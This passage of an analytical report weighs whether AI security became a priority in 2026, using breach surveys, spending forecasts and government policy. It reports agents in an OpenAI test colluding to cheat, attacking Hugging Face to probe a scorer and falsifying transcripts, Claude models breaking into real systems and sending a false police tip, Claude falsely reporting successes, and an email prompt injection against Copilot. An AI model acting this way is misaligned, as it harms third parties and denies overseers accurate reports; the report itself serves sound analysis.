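Mandiant's investigators, however, write in Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that they do not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and they blame human and systemic failures for the vast majority of intrusions. Both accounts could be right. If a thief imitates a manager's voice with AI and persuades the help desk to reset a password, IBM would probably call the breach AI-enabled, while Mandiant might blame the help desk's procedures. The same theft is also voice phishing, so the AI-enabled share overlaps with the traditional categories.

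Verizon and Anthropic also studied 793 people who had used Claude maliciously. They rated fewer than 1 per cent as a high or critical risk (jcmunera, 2026, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). An attacker typically used AI for around 15 of the techniques in a standard catalogue, though some used it for 40 or 50, according to TechTarget. This suggests most attackers wanted help with ordinary work. But the study could not include people Anthropic had failed to catch, who may be more skilled, or anyone using a downloaded model.

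IBM's study is again the main source on attacks against AI systems themselves. More than 20 per cent of the organisations in it reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, compared with 13 per cent in the 2025 edition. That is at least 120 organisations, but the study covered only organisations that had already suffered a breach, so the figure doesn't apply to companies in general. It also doesn't show how many of the attacks used prompt injection. Logging in to a company's chatbot with a stolen password would presumably count too.

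A larger share of the incidents in IBM's study, 43 per cent, involved "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without permission. If an employee pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot, the company may have lost control of the data without being attacked. Companies have good reason to manage how staff use AI, but adding these incidents to the attacks would roughly triple the apparent size of the threat.

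### Attacks by spies and criminals

Researchers have found serious flaws in agents before any known attacker used them. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's work email and files. Hidden instructions in a stranger's email could make Copilot leak confidential data, even if the user never clicked on anything. Such an attack would closely resemble the mailbox theft described earlier, but Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a later leak in an OpenAI sandbox. The security company Check Point reported it privately, OpenAI fixed it in February 2026, and there was no evidence of abuse.

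In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that spies, who it believed worked for the Chinese state, had used Claude to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, from the team that protects the EU's institutions, evidently describes the same campaign. The attackers directed an AI agent against 30 organisations, and it broke into a small number of them by itself. Claude also reported successes it had not had, so the spies had to check its work. The campaign was more remarkable for how little human labour it needed than for the known damage.

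Later cases caused more known damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic connects with Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government body in North Africa. Criminals Anthropic suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records. Another suspected member used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software provider and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

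Some of this would have happened without AI. CERT-EU describes a 2025 campaign in which criminals phoned employees at more than 90 organisations and tricked them into approving a malicious application that gave access to their employers' customer databases. Criminals can therefore steal from many companies at once without AI agents, though agents make it faster and let fewer people do it. Anthropic also stresses that it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones.

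One kind of attack in the ShinyHunters cases fits the strict version of the claim. The criminals stole companies' keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner had lost control of its AI account, although the model itself worked normally.

### Break-ins that no attacker ordered

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a test. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about cheating. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked. They could already produce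 the codes that counted as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

Anthropic's models also broke into real companies during tests. In July the company disclosed three such cases, and two of the victims had not noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. In all four, the company's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake, which explains much of what happened.

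The British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In those runs the model lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, so the rate is weak evidence of what ordinary customers should expect.

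Milder cases occurred outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and submitting forms it should not have. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. In one case, a small model told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and no detective received it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic called the real-world impact of the cases in its report minimal.

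No outside attacker took part in any of these events, so Rescorla's convention makes them safety failures. But Verizon defines an incident by what happened to the information, regardless of who intended it. An agent that enters a company's systems without permission has compromised their confidentiality whether or not a criminal sent it. Either way, the company must find out what the agent reached, close the gap and replace any exposed passwords. Leaving such cases out of a count of security incidents would omit some of the most serious ones on record, but including them would treat as a security problem something that better training of the models might solve.

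### Why the counts may be wrong

Few victims have to report the details needed for a good count. Breach notification laws like California's generally don't require a company to publish whether the thief used AI, or whether one of the company's own AI agents followed a hidden instruction. If an agent leaks a business plan that contains no personal information, the company may not have to tell the public.

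Victims also miss attacks, or find them late. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders had typically been inside for 14 days before anyone detected them, and for 122 days in cases of espionage or of North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them, nearly three months later. AI developers miss attacks too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and missed the fourth break-in. It then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no further case as serious. At Hugging Face, people first thought one or two agents were responsible for an attack that involved roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

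AI makes investigation harder in some ways. Agents in the OpenAI test learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read the rest of the evidence. According to SANS, when Hugging Face's investigators tried to use commercial AI models to analyse their evidence, the models refused because it contained real attack commands, so the investigators switched to an open model.

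Outside the laboratories, investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. A cloned voice shows that they did, but a well-written phishing email or a working exploit looks much the same whether a person or AI wrote it. Survey respondents therefore have to guess, and in 2026 victims may find it more comfortable to blame AI than to admit a lapse such as failing to change a password.

Vendors' definitions can push the numbers up too. "AI-enabled" could cover anything from a campaign run by agents to an email a chatbot translated. IBM sells security products, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes IBM's annual study as one that security teams quietly use to justify next year's budget. Anthropic has mixed incentives, because reports of misuse embarrass the company but also advertise how capable its models are and how closely it monitors them.

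Public databases do not solve the problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists three victims and dates the break-ins between April and July. A few days later, Anthropic published a fourth case, from January.

Changes in a sample can also look like changes in crime. Verizon's 2025 edition covered 12,195 breaches and its 2026 edition more than 22,000. The rise of about 80 per cent may come largely from changes in which organisations contributed records.

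Combining the studies gives an even less reliable figure. For example, multiplying a quarter of Verizon's 22,000 breaches by IBM's $6 million average would put the cost of AI-driven attacks at $33 billion a year. But Verizon's count includes accidents and many small firms, while IBM's average comes from 602 organisations that agreed to interviews. The calculation would also count the full cost of those breaches, although many of the attackers would have succeeded without AI. Nobody has a credible worldwide total, and the damage AI added could be several times higher or lower than any estimate made this way.

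### Losses that changed priorities before

The losses that changed priorities varied widely in size. Code Red and its successor cost an estimated $2.4 billion. California's notification law followed a theft that exposed about 260,000 people, far fewer than many later breaches. In May 2021 criminals used a stolen password to enter the network of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American East Coast. The ransom was only about $4.4 million, but the company shut the pipeline for several days and filling stations ran out of fuel. Within weeks the American government issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines.

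In each case, unlike with Mirai, people with the power to respond suffered the loss or could not ignore it.

The number of records stolen in AI-driven attacks is approaching that of the thefts that once made headlines. Besides the millions of payment cards, the suspected ShinyHunters criminals got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, though they may not have copied them all. The Heartland and Capital One thefts were larger. Matching the estimated cost of Code Red would take 400 breaches at IBM's average of $6 million, before allowing for inflation. There may well have been that many in a year. But 400 companies breached separately are less likely to act together than the customers of one supplier, and each can blame its own settings.

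The strict version of the claim covers only attacks on AI systems, and no known attack of that kind has caused a comparable loss. No prompt injection is publicly known to have emptied a large company's accounts or shut down an essential service, and no government is known to have stolen a leading model.

The Hugging Face incident is the best candidate for an event that has already changed priorities, though mostly among the people who build and test AI. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, and the AI Security Institute, after an incident of its own, stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests. Both organisations were correcting their own mistakes, and an ordinary company that never tests dangerous models had little reason to change anything.

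The theft from the software provider's 200 customers looks more like Code Red, because one supplier's weakness hurt many of its customers at once. But Anthropic did not name the provider, so its other customers cannot use the case to decide whether to leave.

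## What companies spend and what they have changed

In several surveys in 2026, security chiefs ranked AI at or near the top of their priorities. Yet products made specifically to protect AI accounted for only about 1 per cent of the world's security spending that year. The wording of the surveys explains part of the gap. Companies also count much of what they spend on securing AI under other categories.

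### What executives say

The table compares five surveys. The technology research firm ETR (2026) published the earliest in March. Gartner's *CISO Priorities & Investment Trends 2026* (2026), from its network of executive communities, Evanta, came out the same month. The consultancy BCG also surveyed CISOs in March and published the results in August in *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026). Muncaster's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (2026) reports figures from IANS, a security research firm, and his *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* (2026) reports those from the consultancy PwC.

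| Survey | Who answered | Main result | What the question covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETR | 517 security-focused technology leaders | 59% plan to spend more on protecting generative AI | Protecting AI |
| Evanta | Over 1,300 CISOs | "Enabling and Protecting AI" ranked first | Rolling out AI and protecting it, as one option |
| BCG | 302 CISOs | Cloud security ranked first, with 69% planning to spend more | 27 kinds of security product, none of them for AI |
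| IANS | 500 American security executives | 69% put new money into AI | AI in general |
| PwC | 3,934 business and technology leaders | 58% call AI a top-five priority for the security budget | AI in general |

A CISO's new spending on AI might buy a tool that sorts security alerts with AI or a filter that protects a chatbot from prompt injection, but only the filter is AI security. PwC also asked about the two kinds of work separately. Among uses of AI in defence, 50 per cent of respondents chose detecting threats, the most popular option. Among measures for AI itself, 42 per cent chose responsible governance, the most popular, and 38 per cent chose hardening AI platforms. The two lists may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that a good part of the enthusiasm is for AI as a tool.

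Evanta's result partly reflects the design of its questionnaire. The winning option was new that year, and it combines protecting AI with enabling its use, which the rest of the company already wants. Evanta also split the previous winner, "Cyber Resilience", into two options, which came third and fifth. If, for example, each CISO picked one priority and 30 per cent favoured resilience, an even split between those two options could have let AI win with 16 per cent. A question about investment is more informative because Evanta had asked it before. 44 per cent planned to invest in AI, up from 35 per cent a year earlier, compared with 40 per cent for identity and access management.

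ETR asked specifically about protection, so its result is better evidence. For the first time, more firms planned to increase spending on protecting generative AI than on cloud security. ETR's press release calls this the top budget priority, but a count of firms planning an increase doesn't measure how much they spend or how much they plan to add. In the same survey, identity security remained the highest priority overall, by a wide margin.

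The clearest support for the strict version of the claim is PwC's finding that 52 per cent of respondents named attacks on AI systems as the threat their organisations were least prepared for. But people can feel unprepared for a threat and still put other work first.

### New money in flat budgets

In the IANS survey, 55 per cent of executives had kept their security budgets flat or cut them, and median growth was zero. Software's share of the budget rose from 29 to 35 per cent in a year, which Muncaster attributes to AI. A firm with a $10 million security budget in both years would have increased its software spending by 21 per cent, from $2.9 million to $3.5 million, and would have had to cut $600,000 from its other security spending.

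Flat budgets are better evidence of priority than growing ones, since an issue that leads an agenda displaces others. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* covers members of RH-ISAC, a group of retail and hospitality companies that share information about threats. Most expected to invest more in AI-related projects, but many saw no meaningful effect on total security spending, and some were moving money from existing work. AI was also the most common source of friction for their security leaders. Even so, fixing known flaws and limiting access within their networks stayed at the top of their project lists.

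Other surveys found more optimism about security budgets. In PwC's, 84 per cent of security and finance chiefs expected theirs to grow, six percentage points more than a year earlier. The results are hard to compare with those from IANS, because PwC asked people in 71 countries about their expectations, while IANS asked only Americans about what had already happened.

Asked about the next three to five years, 49 per cent of CISOs in BCG's survey expected AI adoption to raise security spending for a year or two before growth returned to normal, and only 15 per cent expected a sustained acceleration. Some of the money may go to tools that disappoint. Software Strategies Blog's *Only 16% govern third-party AI* reports that, across 13 uses of AI in security, only 39 per cent of CISOs told Gartner they had seen a significant return, and 55 per cent said exaggerated promises from vendors had forced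 costly rework.

### About one per cent of security spending

Gartner estimates the securing-AI market, its category for products that protect and govern the use of AI, at $2.8 billion in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. In July 2025 it forecast that spending on all information security would reach $240 billion in 2026. In September 2026 it raised that forecast to $247.5 billion and put 2027 at $276.1 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog. The newer forecast is available only to subscribers, but the blog's author worked from Gartner's data file.

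On those figures, products for securing AI account for about 1.1 per cent of security spending in 2026 and 1.7 per cent in 2027. Gartner's growth rates imply about 0.7 per cent in 2025, so the share is rising by more than half each year. Securing AI also accounts for about 7 per cent of the increase in security spending that Gartner expects from firms in 2027, four times its share of the total. In 2026 home users were expected to spend $9 billion on security software, about three times what organisations spent on securing AI.

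On the narrow reading, AI security would have to become the largest item in security budgets, and it is still far behind. In 2027, cloud security should account for 7.5 per cent of security spending ($20.8 billion) and identity for 9.2 per cent ($25.5 billion).

For the middle and broad readings, total technology spending is the better comparison. Gartner (2026) expects it to reach $6.37 trillion in 2026, so about 4 cents of every $100 spent on technology goes to products for securing AI.

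Gartner expects spending on securing AI to rise by 69 per cent in 2027, faster than spending on AI itself. In November it forecast that the world would spend $4 trillion on AI in 2027, 47.5 per cent more than in 2026. For every $100 spent on AI, firms would spend about 12 cents on products to secure it. The comparison is slightly unfair, because 59 per cent of AI spending goes to infrastructure such as servers and data centres, much of it bought by a few giant companies. Without infrastructure, the figure is about 29 cents. Firms spent about six times as much on cloud security products in 2025, around $1.80 for every $100 of public cloud services.

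In May, Gartner (2026) forecast AI spending of $3.49 trillion for 2027. By November it had raised that forecast by about $560 billion, roughly twice the expected worldwide spending on information security that year. Infrastructure accounted for nine-tenths of the increase. The forecast for "AI cybersecurity" stayed at $86 billion, judging by the November table in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026).

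That $86 billion is 18 times Gartner's own figure for securing AI, and a third figure, from IDC, lies between them.

| Category | Forecast for 2027 | Share of the same firm's total for security |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, securing AI | $4.8 billion | 1.7% |
| IDC, securing AI | $58.3 billion | 16% |
| Gartner, AI cybersecurity | $86 billion | 31% |

Most of the spending in the bottom row seems to be on what Gartner calls AI-amplified security, meaning ordinary security products with AI features, so the row doesn't show that AI security already dominates security budgets. An email filter becomes AI-amplified when its maker adds a language model, even if it protects the same mailboxes at the same price. Gartner says this is "not additive spending". The row doesn't support the loose version of the claim either, because a filter with AI features may mostly be stopping attacks that involve no AI.

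IDC's public page does not explain what its $58.3 billion figure includes. If firms spent 16 per cent of their security budgets on protecting AI, the strict reading might already be close to true, but Software Strategies Blog suspects that the figure covers AI-enabled security tools and services. Gartner's category is probably a better measure for the strict reading because its contents are clearer, though it is too narrow in several ways.

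### What the category misses

Suppose a company deploys 200 agents to handle customers' orders. It spends $40,000 on an AI gateway, which checks and records everything passing between its staff, its agents and the models. It spends another $60,000 to give each agent its own login and $50,000 on a tool that checks which stored files the agents can open. It also pays an engineer $150,000 to spend a year setting the permissions. Of the $300,000 the company has spent on securing its agents, market forecasts would count only the $40,000 gateway as AI security. They would count the logins as identity and the checking tool as cloud security, and would leave out the engineer's salary.

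The spending figures omit salaries, which were the largest part of security budgets in the IANS survey, at about 37 per cent. They also omit most of AI developers' own security work, because the engineers who guard Anthropic's model weights, for example, are salaried employees.

If a fifth of all spending on identity and cloud security in 2027 were really for AI, total spending on AI security would be about $14 billion, or 5 per cent of the market. That would still be less than the remaining spending in either category. AI security would overtake both only if more than roughly 29 per cent of their spending were for AI.

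There is little sign yet that AI agents are causing a hidden surge in identity spending. Such a surge should make identity grow faster than the rest of security, but Gartner expects it to grow by 8.6 per cent in 2027, compared with 11.6 per cent for security as a whole. Within identity, spending is shifting in the expected direction, with tools that restrict powerful accounts growing by 11.7 per cent and tools for checking people's logins by only 2.7 per cent. Cloud security is growing by 25 per cent, but the continuing move to the cloud could explain much of that without AI.

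Gartner's category also includes spending that has little to do with attackers. About a quarter of the 2027 total is for AI usage control, which manages the AI tools employees use, and governance platforms, which help firms follow their own rules and the law.

### Controls in use

Counting the protections that firms have switched on avoids having to work out who paid for them. ETR found that a fifth of organisations had no security controls designed for agents, and only 3 per cent had them running broadly in production. In a BCG survey of 70 practitioners, 41 per cent said their organisations had formal processes for governing AI in use, but only 17 per cent had limits on what agents may do and 16 per cent had prompt injection detection in use. These shares are small for something so many executives call a priority, though many more firms were running trials. Policies also cost less than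 technical limits and don't slow the agents down.

Gartner reports that 98 per cent of board directors expect the risk from cyberattacks to rise over the next two years, and that boards are accepting more technology risk to grow with AI. Some companies may therefore be knowingly accepting the danger because they want AI agents. This counts, at least for now, against the argument that weak defences will limit the use of AI.

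Companies also limit their use of agents for reasons other than security. In PwC's survey, 55 per cent said that doubts about the technology's reliability were preventing wider use. An agent can do damage without being attacked, for example by ordering 1,000 chairs instead of 100. A firm that mainly fears such mistakes would not use agents more widely just because defences against prompt injection improved.

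### Who owns the risk

PwC asked which part of the organisation was accountable for AI risk. Twenty-nine per cent of respondents named the chief information officer, chief technology officer or their department, and 26 per cent named a dedicated AI leader or team. Only 17 per cent named the chief information security officer or the security department.

Gartner's research seems to point the other way. Between 40 and 70 per cent of CISOs were accountable for each of six areas beyond their traditional job, including AI governance. Both results can be right if several people share the responsibility. A CISO may answer for the rules on AI while a technology chief answers for the systems. The surveys also differed in whom they covered. Gartner asked CISOs about their own jobs, whereas PwC asked a much wider group of leaders, who may see the CISO's part as smaller.

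Who owns the risk affects both how much a firm spends on AI security and whether that spending is visible. If the technology chief pays for an agent's safeguards out of the budget for building the agent, AI security could take a growing share of the firm's technology spending without ever becoming the largest item in its security budget. The narrow reading would then look false in the budget figures, even though the middle one had come true. But a technology chief whose bonus depends on launching the agent has a reason to spend little on safeguards. A CISO has the opposite bias but may have no power over the launch.

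Gartner warns firms against "governance theater", in which a committee can raise concerns about an AI system but cannot stop its launch. A firm can look for this problem by asking who can block a launch and whether that person has ever done so.

### Laboratories that stopped training

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026, a more expensive step than buying security products. The first pause, in August, was partly a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI planned to secure its research systems better and to expand its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. It also moved resources from training to safety, as Heath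 (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

The second pause began in late September, after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. Within days, the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reported that training had resumed by 23 October, about four weeks after it stopped, once OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access.

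The two pauses lasted about six weeks in total. In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, and Microsoft's halt on Windows in 2002 lasted only a little longer. But Microsoft retrained everyone who worked on Windows, while the laboratories stopped only their largest training runs.

OpenAI was responding to safety failures, but its remedies were mostly those a security department would use against an intruder, such as cutting connections and watching activity more closely. Anthropic's delay fits the strict version of the claim better, because one of its two main aims was to protect model weights from theft. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

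Some readers of that post doubted that the delay was much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. One asked whether the company had finished a round of initial training and would have spent the time refining the results anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to alignment and safety, which would be harder to explain as routine.

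In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who want a pause as soon as possible, consider Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but think it does not go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Even if that is right, six weeks can be a serious sacrifice for a company whose rivals are only a few months behind.

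## What governments and the public put first

Only governments can set binding rules for every AI laboratory at once or make an agreement with China. By late 2026 British and American leaders were speaking often about AI and security, but few of their measures aimed to protect AI from attackers. Most dealt with ordinary cyber defence or with the danger of losing control of AI systems.

### Two institutes with new names

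When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would concentrate on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The threats they listed are mostly crimes that people might commit with AI, not attacks on AI systems, so "security" in the new name largely meant preventing misuse.

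The institute also kept working on AI that escapes control. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The MP Liam Byrne published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In it, the institute's staff say they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Under Rescorla's convention, the letter is a warning about AI safety.

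The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and to look for back doors in foreign ones. That September, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This was a test of AI security in the strict sense, although Washington has an interest in finding Chinese models inferior. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies have since agreed to let the center assess the capabilities and security of early versions of their models.

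The institute with "security" in its name gave its most prominent warning about safety. Some of the clearest government work on AI security has come from the institute with neither "safety" nor "security" in its name.

### Britain's greatest security challenge

In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, wrote that AI may become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade", according to The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026). Cooper meant national security, so her statement gives the broad reading less official support than it seems to. Turner's *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks* lists the dangers Cooper had in mind as the destabilising of democracies, automated cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Of these, only the cyberattacks fall under even the loose version of the claim.

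AI was also only one of several concerns in Cooper's (2026) essay, *Britain's place in the new world order*, which described a "perfect storm" of geopolitical instability, economic coercion, technological change and a damaged climate. She noted that countries agreed on nuclear rules only after Hiroshima, and she wanted rules for AI before any comparable disaster. She has since left office, so others will decide whether AI stays near the top of British foreign policy.

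Burnham did so in November. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and set up a cabinet committee on AI that he chairs. But his central principle was that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four guardrails he proposed: control over AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and making AI a force for good. Only the last mentions keeping AI from "bad actors".

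The threat of attacks had more influence on the spending announced that day. The government put £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The total is less than 0.1 per cent of annual UK public spending, and part of it is for testing models rather than defence.

A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had made the subject urgent. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, though investigations were continuing. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. That is a striking rise, but the comparison does not show how many attacks were reported, and organisations may have become quicker to suspect AI.

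Britain's main legislation on the subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is not yet law. Ministers announced it in July 2024 and were still promising to pass it in November 2026. It would tighten the rules for health, energy and water services, extend them to data centres and companies that run other firms' IT, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Nearly all of these measures concern attackers, whether or not they use AI.

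In October the government said it would consider extending the same rules to AI systems that evade human oversight, and to near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This would be another example of the recasting Altman predicted, because a security law would be used to handle a safety problem. According to the same press release, two pilot projects using advanced AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems.

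The AI minister, Narayan (2026), announced those measures in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, which also covered people's fears for their jobs, a ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent, and a social media ban for under-16s. Burnham had given Narayan a seat in the cabinet, which is good evidence that AI as a whole has become a priority, but AI security is only one of the subjects Narayan brings there.

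### Washington's order and accord

The executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 comes closest among recent American measures to treating AI security as a priority. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes its three aims, which are to harden government and private computer systems against outside threats, to protect American inventions from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", and to develop the country's AI capabilities. The first two concern attackers, and the second could cover the theft of models.

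The order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Participation is voluntary for companies. An earlier draft would have given officials 90 days to review a powerful model before its release. The final order allowed 30 after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. In September a coalition of campaigners complained that the government had not published the framework for these reviews (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of a review deals with attackers.

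The order gave CISA new duties, but the agency had lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, and that year the administration proposed cutting its budget by almost $500 million. CISA also missed the October 2025 deadline for a rule that Congress ordered in 2022, and moved the final version to May 2026. The rule would make operators of critical infrastructure report serious attacks, and their reports would help fill some of the gaps in the figures on AI-driven attacks.

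On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's parent SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, a company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and should prevent them from hacking into systems on their own. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor should check them again. Fourth, a committee of independent directors should oversee everyone involved.

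The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a first board review by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

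The accord is mostly about AI safety. Its clause on unintended hacking responds to models that broke into other companies' systems without being told to, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, deals specifically with theft or prompt injection. An auditor checking a company's controls might look at how it guards its weights, but the accord does not require this.

The accord is also not legally binding. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets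 deadline for external auditor*). The National Security Agency had warned about such discoveries the day before. The two statements are compatible, since a threat can be real without being immediate, but the reassurance gives companies less reason to hurry.

For most of the year, the administration's first aim was growth. At a summit in India in February, its delegation promoted AI adoption, national sovereignty over AI, and American exports, and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The first such summit, in Britain in 2023, had focused on safety, as the news site MeriTalk notes, whereas the India declaration stresses "the importance of security in AI systems". The same sentence of the declaration also endorses voluntary measures led by industry. In September, under US chairmanship,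 the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) opened with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress.

### What the laws require

Binding duties are better evidence of priority than declarations. The table shows how much of each law concerns attackers.

| Law | Status | The part that concerns attackers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Protection of unreleased model weights, one of ten subjects a developer's published safety framework must cover |
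| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report serious incidents instead of 15 days |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar again, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Protection of the most capable models and their hardware, one of four extra duties for their makers; "high-risk" systems must resist attacks such as poisoned training data |
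| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | Nearly all of it, but for every product with digital parts |

The state laws mostly address catastrophes, and their main duties apply only to large developers. California's law covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A model might cause such an event by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

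California's law requires developers to report unauthorised copying of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model and hurt nobody with it, the developer would not have to tell the state under that rule. Brundage's fear that companies would keep model thefts quiet therefore still applies, even though California has required companies to disclose thefts of personal data since 2003.

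The EU's AI Act goes further as written, because it names particular attacks and covers high-risk systems from many more companies, such as those that use AI to screen job applicants. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which include resistance to attack, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

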